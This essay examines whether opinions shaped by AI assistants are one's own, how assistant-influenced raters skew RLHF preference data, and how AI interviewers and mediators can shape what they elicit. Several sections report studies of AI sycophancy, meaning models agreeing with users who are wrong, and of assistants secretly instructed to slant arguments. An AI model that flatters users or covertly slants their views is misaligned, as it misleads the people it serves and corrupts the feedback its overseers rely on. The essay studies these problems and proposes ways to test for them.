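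Frankfurt accepted that someone like Beth is responsible for what she does. In a later reply that Cyr quotes, he wrote that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it doesn't matter whether these are natural forces or other people's designs. Cyr defends him by pointing out that everyone's first free choices come from a character they didn't choose. If those choices can be free, Beth's can be too, although she has less control than someone who shaped her own character.

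This argument shows that people needn't have chosen their starting point. It is less convincing about later changes, because the psychologists first removed the values by which Beth could have judged the new ones. The resident is in a much better position than Beth because her assistant didn't change her values. It only influenced what she was thinking about, so she can still judge the argument about the shops by her own standards. But if she never thinks about the traffic on the next street, her endorsement doesn't show what she would conclude if she did.

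Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also thought that people must identify with what motivates them, but added that they must come to do so in a way that meets certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his later wording, which excludes influences that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". This rules out Beth's case. It helps less with an assistant that offers true but one-sided arguments, because we would first need to know when an influence is alien. Vice argues that people can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous.

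### How the view came about

John Christman argues that a person's history matters. Mele quotes his original conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development when they attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

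In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later asked instead whether people would feel deeply alienated from a trait if they knew how it developed. He imagines a devoted revolutionary who has forgotten that her devotion began with being kidnapped and tortured. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. People don't have to approve of the history, though. Someone can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept how they turned out.

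Suppose the resident learns that her assistant had hidden instructions to favour the closure. She may resent this and still think the argument about the shops is sound, in which case the conclusion is hers on Christman's account. It is not hers if she feels that the letter expresses someone else's view and no longer wants to defend it. She may not know in advance how she would react, so she could be sincerely wrong about whether the view is her own. This counts in the account's favour, because people are bad at remembering where their ideas came from.

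One objection is that nobody knows the full history of their opinions. Cyr makes a similar point against the idea that free will requires knowing where one's character came from. Christman can reply that his condition is hypothetical and applies to one trait at a time. It depends on how the resident would react if she knew how she came to want the closure, not on whether she knows why she likes small shops.

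It is harder to know whether to trust her reaction. Christman requires that the reflection not be distorted by such things as drugs, intimidation or an education that discourages questions. In the second co-writing attitude experiment, people who learned afterwards that the assistant was biased on average kept their new opinions. They may have considered how they had formed their views and accepted it, or the assistant may have changed which considerations came to mind when they reflected. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Christman also acknowledges that reflection can mislead people who haven't been manipulated. His example is Thomas Hardy's Jude, who persuades himself that his love for his cousin is only friendly concern.

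### Answering for it with reasons

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) starts from how people know what they believe. If someone asks the resident whether she believes the closure would help the shops, she normally thinks about the shops, not about herself. In Moran's terms, "Do I believe this?" is transparent to "Is it true?" By answering the second question, she makes up her mind and takes responsibility for what she believes.

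In the book, Moran contrasts this with producing a belief in oneself from outside, for example through drugs or mental discipline. People who do this are passive towards the belief, much as they are towards the pain when they pinch themselves. A view that someone holds for reasons, however, depends on those reasons. For example, someone who wants to change jobs may stop wanting to after learning that the new job involves heavier lifting.

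If the resident discovers that most of the shops' customers arrive by car, her support for the closure should therefore weaken, unless the noise is reason enough to close the street. Bem's self-perception theory would predict that, on rereading her own letter, she infers that she must agree with it. Moran's account also explains why this inference is odd. She would be learning about herself as a stranger might, without having considered whether the street should close.

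Critics have called this account too rationalistic, since people hold many views they never deliberated about and can't easily put into words. Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, answers that people can use reason without being so articulate about it. A dancer following music is using reason too, because she is trying to get something right and can correct herself. Similarly, the resident may be unable to explain why the street feels unfriendly, but her feeling can still respond to what the street is like.

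In the choice blindness experiments, people fluently defended choices they hadn't made, so being able to give reasons for a view doesn't show that it is one's own. Moran can reply that the view has to depend on the reasons. But neither the resident nor the council can tell whether her view does just from hearing her defend it.

The farming trial is a harder case for Moran. Many of the analysts could probably have defended their choices and would have changed them if someone had found a flaw in the argument. On his account, those choices were theirs, even though a coin flip had determined most of them. He could say that the coin determined only which good argument they heard, and that they responded to it reasonably. I think that is right, but it means that someone can be fully answerable for a conclusion they reached only because of which side the assistant took.

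### A tool as part of one's thinking

Frankfurt, Christman and Moran would all treat the assistant as an outside influence. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that some tools are part of the user's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

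An opponent could say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Otto relies on the notebook so constantly that mentioning it in every explanation of his behaviour would be as pointless as mentioning Inga's memory in every explanation of hers. They list four features that make the case clear. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily access the information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They aren't sure the last feature is necessary.

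The resident's own notes about her street could meet all four conditions. Her assistant may meet the first three if she uses it constantly and trusts it, but she hasn't already endorsed a new suggestion. If past endorsement isn't necessary, an assistant she never checks is a better candidate for being part of her mind than one she checks carefully. Automatic endorsement is fairly safe for Otto because he wrote the entries himself. If the resident endorsed suggestions automatically, she would adopt the assistant's slant without examining it.

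Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has tampered with, but don't answer. They suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. If the assistant really were part of the resident's mind, a company that secretly biased it would be doing something closer to altering her memory than to arguing with her. On the extended mind view, she therefore has stronger grounds to complain about hidden influence, even though the assistant's contribution is more her own.

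### Being told, being persuaded and being manipulated

People can come to believe the same thing through testimony or through reasons. If the assistant says that shops in a nearby town gained trade after a closure and the resident takes its word for it, she has learned this from testimony, and her belief is only as good as the assistant's reliability. If it instead gives her a reason, such as that people on foot stop to look in windows, she can check this against her own experience and no longer needs its word. The two often mix. She can see for herself that people look in windows, but she may be trusting the assistant that they would spend enough to replace the customers who drive.

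Manipulation is harder to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, describes it as a form of power that gets people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do, and says that distinguishing it from persuasion and coercion is important and difficult. Other accounts define it as hidden influence, as influence that subverts autonomy, or as influence that bypasses reason. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, all three face serious counterexamples. The most influential account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues also fails, treats manipulation as trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator regards as the norms of belief, desire or emotion.

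Manipulators don't have to say anything false. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the tactic of focusing a person's attention on something they fear about an option and heightening that fear. A company could likewise instruct an assistant to mention only the benefits of the closure, knowing that there was a good case against it. On the trickery account, this would be manipulation if the company did it to make residents surer than the evidence justified.

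If a model picked up its lean by accident in training, nobody is trying to make the resident believe anything, so on the trickery account no one has manipulated her, even if the lean produces exactly the same letter. Whether someone manipulated her matters a great deal for deciding who is to blame, but less for deciding whether she can stand by her conclusion, because she has seen the same arguments and missed the same objections whether the lean was deliberate or accidental.

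### If the reasons are good, does their origin matter?

Many people would say the resident needn't worry about any of this if the argument about the shops is sound. We don't think a student's belief in a theorem is less her own because a teacher showed her the proof. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* similarly argues that if autonomy required people to be the ultimate source of their values, nobody would have it, so it need only require that they can assess their values critically. It would also be odd if the same argument could be the resident's own when a neighbour suggested it but not when an assistant did.

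This position is right about individual arguments. Rejecting a good argument because a machine produced it would make the resident's view more independent but worse. The position is weaker for the conclusion as a whole. A good argument about shops doesn't settle whether to close a street the way a proof settles whether a theorem is true, since there may be equally good arguments on the other side. The resident can judge the reasons in front of her without knowing where they came from, but knowing who selected them and which side the selector tends to favour helps her judge what might be missing.

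The source of advice also matters more when everyone shares it. Suppose that 100 residents are undecided, that advice determines the views of 20 of them, and that the other 80 split evenly. If each resident asks a different friend, and half the friends favour the closure, about 50 residents will end up in favour. If they all ask an assistant that favours it, 60 will. All 60 could endorse their letters and defend them with good reasons, but the council would be wrong to treat their agreement as 60 independent judgements.

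Newspapers and textbooks have long influenced many people in the same direction, but readers often know a newspaper's politics, and its critics can read the same article they do. An assistant gives each resident differently worded suggestions in private, so its lean is hard to see unless someone compares many conversations. Friends also influence each other, but a friend who loses an argument with the resident may say something different to the next person, while the assistant will usually start the next conversation with the same lean.

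This makes agreement between residents weaker evidence that they are right, and gives each of them more reason to look for arguments the assistant left out. Each resident's conclusion is still as much her own as if a friend had persuaded her.

### Tests a person can apply

The most direct test is for the resident to ask whether she would still hold her view if the assistant had argued the other side equally well. This reversed-lean test addresses the problem the other accounts handle least well, which is that she might have endorsed and defended the opposite conclusion just as sincerely.

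She can't answer this reliably by imagining it, since most people in the co-writing experiments didn't think the assistant had influenced them. Asking the AI for the opposing case in a new conversation is better, but she will read it after writing a letter in favor of the closure. Even the coin flip in the farming trial couldn't show which analysts would have chosen differently.

A stubborn person would pass the test on every subject, including those on which they are wrong. A sensible person might fail it on a question of fact if the assistant had given them convincing but false figures, which is always a risk of relying on testimony. Failing is most informative when both sides can make an honest case from the same facts. The resident should then compare the two cases and ask why one outweighs the other. If she can't say, she should tell the council that she finds it a close call.

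A test based on Christman's account is to imagine a full description of how she reached her view, including what the assistant left out, and ask whether she would be comfortable showing it to the council. The test could reveal that she never checked an important claim. But she may not remember enough to describe the process accurately, and a general dislike of AI could lead her to disown a good argument.

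Following Moran, she could also write down what would change her mind before she finds out. She might decide to drop the argument about the shops if more than half of their customers come by car, and then ask the shopkeepers. If the answer is 70 percent and she still wants the closure, she should check whether the noise was reason enough all along or she has just thought of a new argument to replace the old one. Even a careful answer will depend on her having asked about the right things, and the idea of asking about the shops may have come from the assistant.

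## Is feedback from people who use AI still good training data?

Suppose an AI company pays the resident to help train its next model. It shows her two answers to the question "Should our town close its shopping street to cars?", one for the closure and one against. She picks the one for the closure because the argument about the shops, which she got from her assistant, now seems obvious to her. The choice may well be her own on any of the philosophers' accounts. But the company wants to use it as evidence of what people prefer, so it matters whether thousands of other raters got the same argument from the same assistant.

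### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF uses choices like hers to train a language model in three steps. First, people choose between two answers to the same question, over many such pairs. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores answers, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for answering too differently from how it did before.

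The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance that people prefer A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference. Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, and a larger difference brings the chance closer to 0 or 100. Suppose 60 percent of unaided raters prefer A. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the fitted difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If the raters have an assistant that leans towards closures and 75 percent of them prefer A, the odds are 3 and the fitted difference is 1.10.

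The third step can enlarge this. If β is the weight that the developer puts on the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Say the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, and β is 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the score difference, which squares the odds.

| Raters | Prefer A | Odds | Fitted score difference | Model's odds of A after training | Model gives A |
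|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Helped by a leaning assistant | 75% | 3 | 1.10 | 9 | 90% |

The assistant shifted the raters toward A by 15 percentage points and the trained model by 21. With β at 1, the model would have matched the raters' proportions exactly. With β at 0.25, it would give A 84 percent of the time if trained on unaided ratings and 99 percent if trained on assisted ones. The model trained on assisted ratings would hardly ever argue for keeping the street open, although a quarter of those raters preferred that answer.

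Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same solution, with β as the inverse of this weight, to explain why models often become more sycophantic after RLHF, meaning more inclined to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

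Under the formula, training increases both sycophancy, which depends on what the user believes, and an assistant's lean, which pushes every user in the same direction. The formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates. A model that almost never gave answer A before training would still rarely give it afterwards.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who asked the question rates the answers, because people may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested this. If they are right, an assistant that helped change the resident's mind about closures a week earlier could bias her ratings even if she didn't have it open while rating.

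### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

Companies usually deal with unreliable ratings by collecting more of them. This reduces the effect of errors that differ from rater to rater, because mistakes favoring A and mistakes favoring B roughly cancel out, but it doesn't correct an error that most raters share. With 100 assisted raters, the share preferring A would be 75 percent, give or take 8.5 points. With 10,000, it would be within a point of 75, and no closer to the 60 percent that unaided raters would have given.

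Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the effects of stress on raters average out if stress pushes some ratings up and others down, but remain if it mostly pushes ratings the same way, even when the raters never meet. The paper has no data from raters, so it doesn't show that stress has this effect, but the reasoning applies equally to an assistant that all the raters use.

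Some common ways of cleaning the data would make the problem worse. If the company asks five people about each pair and keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 68 percent of the time with unaided raters and 90 percent with assisted ones, so the gap grows from 15 points to 22 before any training. Dropping raters who often disagree with the others would mostly remove those who ignored the assistant.

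Raters also sometimes disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once in two public datasets. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harm of two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Such inconsistency was common in one of the datasets, where the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated.

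Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings express no preference, or one the rater formed on the spot. They suggest giving less weight to ratings that fail consistency checks. That seems sensible for unaided raters, but an assistant that gives the same advice every time would make its users more consistent, so those who followed it most closely would pass the checks most easily.

### How many raters use AI?

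For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and writing style, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. Summarising is a task people typically give to chatbots, and they warned that the figures might be lower for other tasks.

Later estimates depend heavily on the platform used to recruit workers. In surveys of 250 people in total, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that under 10 percent of participants on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk gave AI-assisted answers. Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste reduced AI use, but didn't necessarily improve the answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from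 online workers said they had seen AI-written ones. The share was higher among the more experienced researchers, so some of the less experienced ones may have missed AI-written answers.

The most direct evidence is more reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers and a comparison of 408 regular ChatGPT users' chat histories with their records of completed studies. AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a small number of people, but the researchers who commissioned the work routinely approved them.

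None of these studies covered people comparing answers for RLHF. Choosing A or B takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less reason to ask a chatbot, unless the two answers are long and technical. The chat histories also show only whether AI helped with a particular submission. The resident would count as an unaided rater because she formed her view of street closures earlier, while writing to her council.

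### What suggested labels do to ratings

Developers can also have an AI propose labels for people to review. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, people labelled 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, choosing from 20 themes such as "getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

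When people chose themes for quotes on their own, the majority's choices included 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested for the same quotes. That figure rose to between 81 and 87 percent when people saw the suggestions. Telling one group that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. People who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident.

This changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Annotators working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotes, while those given one form of the suggestions found it in 19. It also made GPT-4 look better. On a standard measure of how well two sets of labels match, where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those it had influenced. A company that checked its model against labels the model had influenced would greatly overestimate how well it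 understood people.

The experiment doesn't show that the unaided labels were more accurate. Someone choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one, and the suggestions may have reminded people of themes that really were there.

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge whether short news extracts leaned left, right or neither, then showed them a GPT-4 label with an explanation and let them judge again. Agreement with the AI rose from 61 to 72 percent. No group read the extracts twice without AI, so some people may have changed their minds just because they reread the text. But rereading should have moved people away from the AI's label as well as towards it, and out of 372 judgements, 42 moved to the label and only three moved away from it.

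Longer explanations changed more judgements. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to its label 42 percent of the time after a three-point explanation and 15 percent of the time after a single sentence. People also became about half a point more confident on a 7-point scale, whether or not the AI's label matched the publisher's usual politics. A developer therefore couldn't use raters' confidence to pick out the judgements the AI had improved.

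### When the help makes ratings better

The worked example treated the shift from 60 to 75 percent as a distortion. Suppose instead that A and B are mathematical proofs and that B has a mistake in the middle. Unaided raters prefer A only 60 percent of the time because the mistake is hard to see. An AI critique points to the line where B goes wrong, raters check it, and 75 percent prefer A. The fitted score difference is again 1.10 and the trained model again gives A 90 percent of the time, but here that is the desired result because A is the correct proof.

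The main argument for giving raters AI help is that people can't reward correct answers they can't recognise, and unaided raters will miss more as answers get longer and more technical. They may instead reward whatever looks convincing. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which covers labelling texts in several languages, a model caught cases that human annotators had overlooked, such as a writer who revealed that they were vegetarian by complaining that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The annotators saw the model's labels only after recording their own, so they could correct omissions while keeping a record of their unaided judgments.

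Raters need to be able to check the help they get, though. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. People caught 82 percent of misspelled numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth didn't help, and people who had to type in the right figure after rejecting the AI's made fewer corrections. People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate. Everyone had AI suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better alone.

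A rater can test a critique of a proof against the proof, but checking a critique of the answers about the shopping street for errors won't show whether it is one-sided. The critique could correctly point out that A ignores the traffic on the next street, or that B ignores what the shops might gain. If it makes only one of these points, it will favour one answer. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), which discusses AI reviews of scientific papers, describes a similar problem in a small feasibility study. Detailed AI critiques covered many issues but also influenced which ones the human supervisors paid attention to.

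Ghafouri and colleagues similarly accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but doubt that they do on questions about political neutrality, harm or controversial advice. Many real answers contain both kinds of material. An answer about the shops, for example, might include a factual claim that most customers arrive by car and a judgment about how much the shops' trade should count against a neighbour's sleep. Developers could ask raters about the two separately and provide AI help only with the facts, though a rater who has just read a critique of the facts may find it hard to set aside when making the judgment.

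Replacing the raters with an AI judge wouldn't solve the problem either. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model. Developers don't need preferences when a program can check the answer, as with a computer-verified proof. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make human feedback less important, but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on it.

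### Approval and accuracy

Even on questions with a right answer, people may reward something other than accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. They first tested the versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed subjects such as a four-day working week with one version and rated that version from 1 to 5.

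| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People liked the most accurate version least. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. The sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already very agreeable. On three sets of questions where 50 percent would be neutral, the ordinary version sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time.

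This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy discussions, where there was often no right answer. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. They also rated a whole conversation, whereas RLHF raters usually compare two answers.

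It does show that approval is a risky substitute for accuracy. A developer who trained on these satisfaction ratings would steer away from the version that best withstood pressure. The ratings don't differ because one version persuaded more people, since opinions changed about equally often with all four. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, writers similarly liked AI text less when it represented their political stance more faithfully, so a reward model fitted to their choices would have learned to favor text that overstates people's views. Approval can therefore mislead training even if no assistant has influenced the raters' opinions.

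### Measuring how far ratings follow the assistant

A developer can't tell from the ratings alone how much of a 75 percent preference came from the assistant. It could find out by randomising which side the assistant favours, as the farming trial did with its analysts. For each pair of answers, a coin flip would decide whether the assistant argues for A or B, using only true statements. Some raters would work without the assistant.

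Suppose 75 percent of raters prefer A when the assistant argues for A, and 45 percent prefer A when it argues for B. The assistant's lean then shifts ratings by 30 percentage points. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a model trained on ratings collected while the assistant argued for A would recommend the closure 90 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on the other ratings. A few hundred ratings would be enough to detect the 30-point shift. Detecting a five-point shift would take around 1,500 ratings for each lean, and more if the same people rated many pairs.

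The developer should run the test separately on questions with known answers, with the assistant sometimes arguing for the wrong one, and compare how much the assistant helps when it is right with how much it harms when it is wrong. If raters follow good critiques and reject bad ones, the help is worth having. This comparison isn't possible on questions of value, where raters who follow the assistant may have deferred to it or been persuaded by a good argument. In either case, their rating would have been different if the coin had landed the other way, so it is weak evidence of what people want.

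The test covers only the assistant inside the rating tool. To look for influence from elsewhere, the developer could ask the same people to rate new pairs a week later without help. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people kept making an AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off, so some of the lean might remain.

Keeping the coin flip permanently would also turn a shared error into one that differs between raters. In the example, the average of 75 and 45 percent is 60, the figure for unaided raters. The two leans won't always cancel out exactly, because one side may have better arguments. The ratings also become less informative as people rely more on the assistant. If every rater followed it, each pair would come out at 50 percent, whatever the raters would have preferred on their own.

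## Can an AI ask people what they want without shaping the answer?

In RLHF comparisons, people indicate what they want indirectly, by choosing between two answers, and can't explain themselves. A developer could instead have a language model interview people about how an AI should behave, which would let them explain. A council could use the same method to ask residents about a street. But the way someone asks about a preference can change the answer, as psychologists knew long before language models existed.

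### Preferences made in the asking

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Over many plays, the two would pay almost the same on average:

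- safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- risky bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they put a higher price on the risky one. The opposite reversal happened only 6 percent of the time, so carelessness can't explain the pattern. Indifference can't explain it either, because students said they felt about as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the others. These bets were imaginary, but 14 other students played for real money after long instructions and repeated chances to reconsider. They still reversed 56 percent of their choices of the safe bet.

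When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust down, often not far enough, so starting from $16 gives the risky bet a high price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so other features matter more. If the students already had a settled value for each bet, both methods should have revealed it. Instead, each method seems to have partly created the preference it recorded.

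Psychologists call such preferences constructed. *DimSteer* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool, cites Slovic's argument that people often form their preferences on the spot, influenced by the options and tradeoffs in front of them. They may not feel any conflict, even when their answers are inconsistent. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safe bet three times but priced the risky one higher three times. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah".

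Collins and James (2015) found that researchers can make the two answers agree more often just by using a method that better matches a simple choice, without people becoming more rational at a deeper level. So agreement between two similar methods is weak evidence that the person had the preference all along.

The bets in each pair were about equally good, so the way people were asked could easily affect which one they preferred. Nobody would expect a pricing question to make people prefer losing $4 to winning it. But the resident's question about her street is probably more like the choice between the bets. She might choose the closure over a new playground and still accept a larger tax increase for the playground.

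### Interviews with open questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge. It then used the transcript to predict how the person would judge new cases, and the researchers compared these predictions with the person's judgements. In six of ten comparisons, the predictions were better than those based on a paragraph people had written about their preferences without being questioned, though some of these differences could be chance.

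The model can influence people's answers through how it words its questions. One open question asked about the role of "societal systems and structures in creating situations where someone might feel compelled" to steal a loaf of bread. Someone who sees theft as a personal failing has to answer a question that already assumes society plays a part. Predicting people's views accurately doesn't rule out this kind of influence, because an interviewer that talked people into the views it expected would also predict them well.

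To check whether GPT-4's interviews changed people's answers, Li and colleagues compared the people it had interviewed with people who had written a paragraph alone. About the same share of each group said yes to the test questions, so the interviews probably didn't push everyone strongly in one direction. But changes in opposite directions would cancel out. With only 20 to 30 people per method and topic, the study could also have missed a shift of ten percentage points on a single question.

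Researchers can limit what an AI interviewer may ask. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with a person or an AI about times they had needed help with their studies. The researchers wrote the main questions, and the AI could only rephrase them and add follow-ups. The AI asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers and got about 65 percent more text. The answers seemed about equally specific, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a 5-point scale. It also didn't test whether a different interviewer would have led the same student to a different view.

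An AI interviewer can also affect the result after the person has finished answering. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that the AI may misunderstand responses or leave relevant details out of its summary.

### Values cards and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted to find out what people care about beneath their opinions. They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to one of three difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed each person about what they would pay attention to in such a choice. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect, or about a time when they had lived by it. It then drafted a "values card", a short list of things to attend to,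 which the person could edit until satisfied.

GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values for each situation, they used PageRank, a method in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a high-ranking value.

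About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and those who began with ideological statements felt this as often as the rest. But the method starts from a fixed definition of what counts as a value. One of the paper's examples pairs the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with a card about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. A believer might approve that card because nothing in it is wrong, even though it leaves out the leader's authority, which was what mattered to them. It would help to know how many people would also approve a card drafted from a stranger's interview.

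The stories give the model even more influence, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the stories and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They found only one small cycle in the graph, which suggests that participants agreed about which values were wiser. But GPT-4 had proposed the changes, so the consistency could partly come from the model. Showing half the participants each story in reverse would test this. If most of them also thought the person had become wiser, the arrow in the graph would reflect the storytelling.

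*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives moral graphs a larger role than earlier work did, discussing them as part of a plan to carry people's values from individual users through AI systems to markets and democratic institutions. A slant in the first interview could then affect every later stage.

### Group statements and the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for a group to agree on. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

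Typically, five people each wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system treated these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading drafts. The participants then ranked these drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a set of revised statements.

People preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, though the mediators were other participants with some training, not professionals. The revisions also responded to what people had written. In a separate experiment, groups preferred revisions that took account of their criticisms over ones that ignored them.

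Groups moved towards agreement during the process, and the difference between the percentages of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight points. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their groups didn't converge. This is good evidence that mediation did more than expose people to other views. It also means the drafting can change what people think, which is a drawback if the purpose is to find out what they already thought.

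Tessler and colleagues tested whether the model's slant explained the changes in people's opinions. They used software to place the opinions and statements on a scale from disagreement to agreement. When a group's statements leaned more towards agreement than its members' opinions, the group didn't reliably move further towards agreement. This makes it less likely that the model simply pushed people towards one side, but a single scale can't show which arguments were missing. The researchers also didn't randomly assign groups to mediators with opposite leans. In a later assembly of 200 people, separate groups moved in the same direction on about five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent. Good arguments could have caused these shared shifts, but so could a mediator that gave every group a similar emphasis.

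After each round, people also said which text best expressed their current view. They chose the final group statement 66.6 percent of the time, yet reported no change of view 60.3 percent of the time. So in at least a quarter of cases, people said their view hadn't changed but that the group's text expressed it better than their own. They may have found better words for the same view, like some of the writers who preferred an AI version of their opinion, or they may have changed their minds without noticing.

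Approval shows that people can accept a statement, but they might not have written it themselves and might prefer one they never saw. Tessler's team points out that people may also approve a statement because it fairly summarises a disagreement. The team trained its system to win approval, so high approval mostly shows that the training worked. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself.

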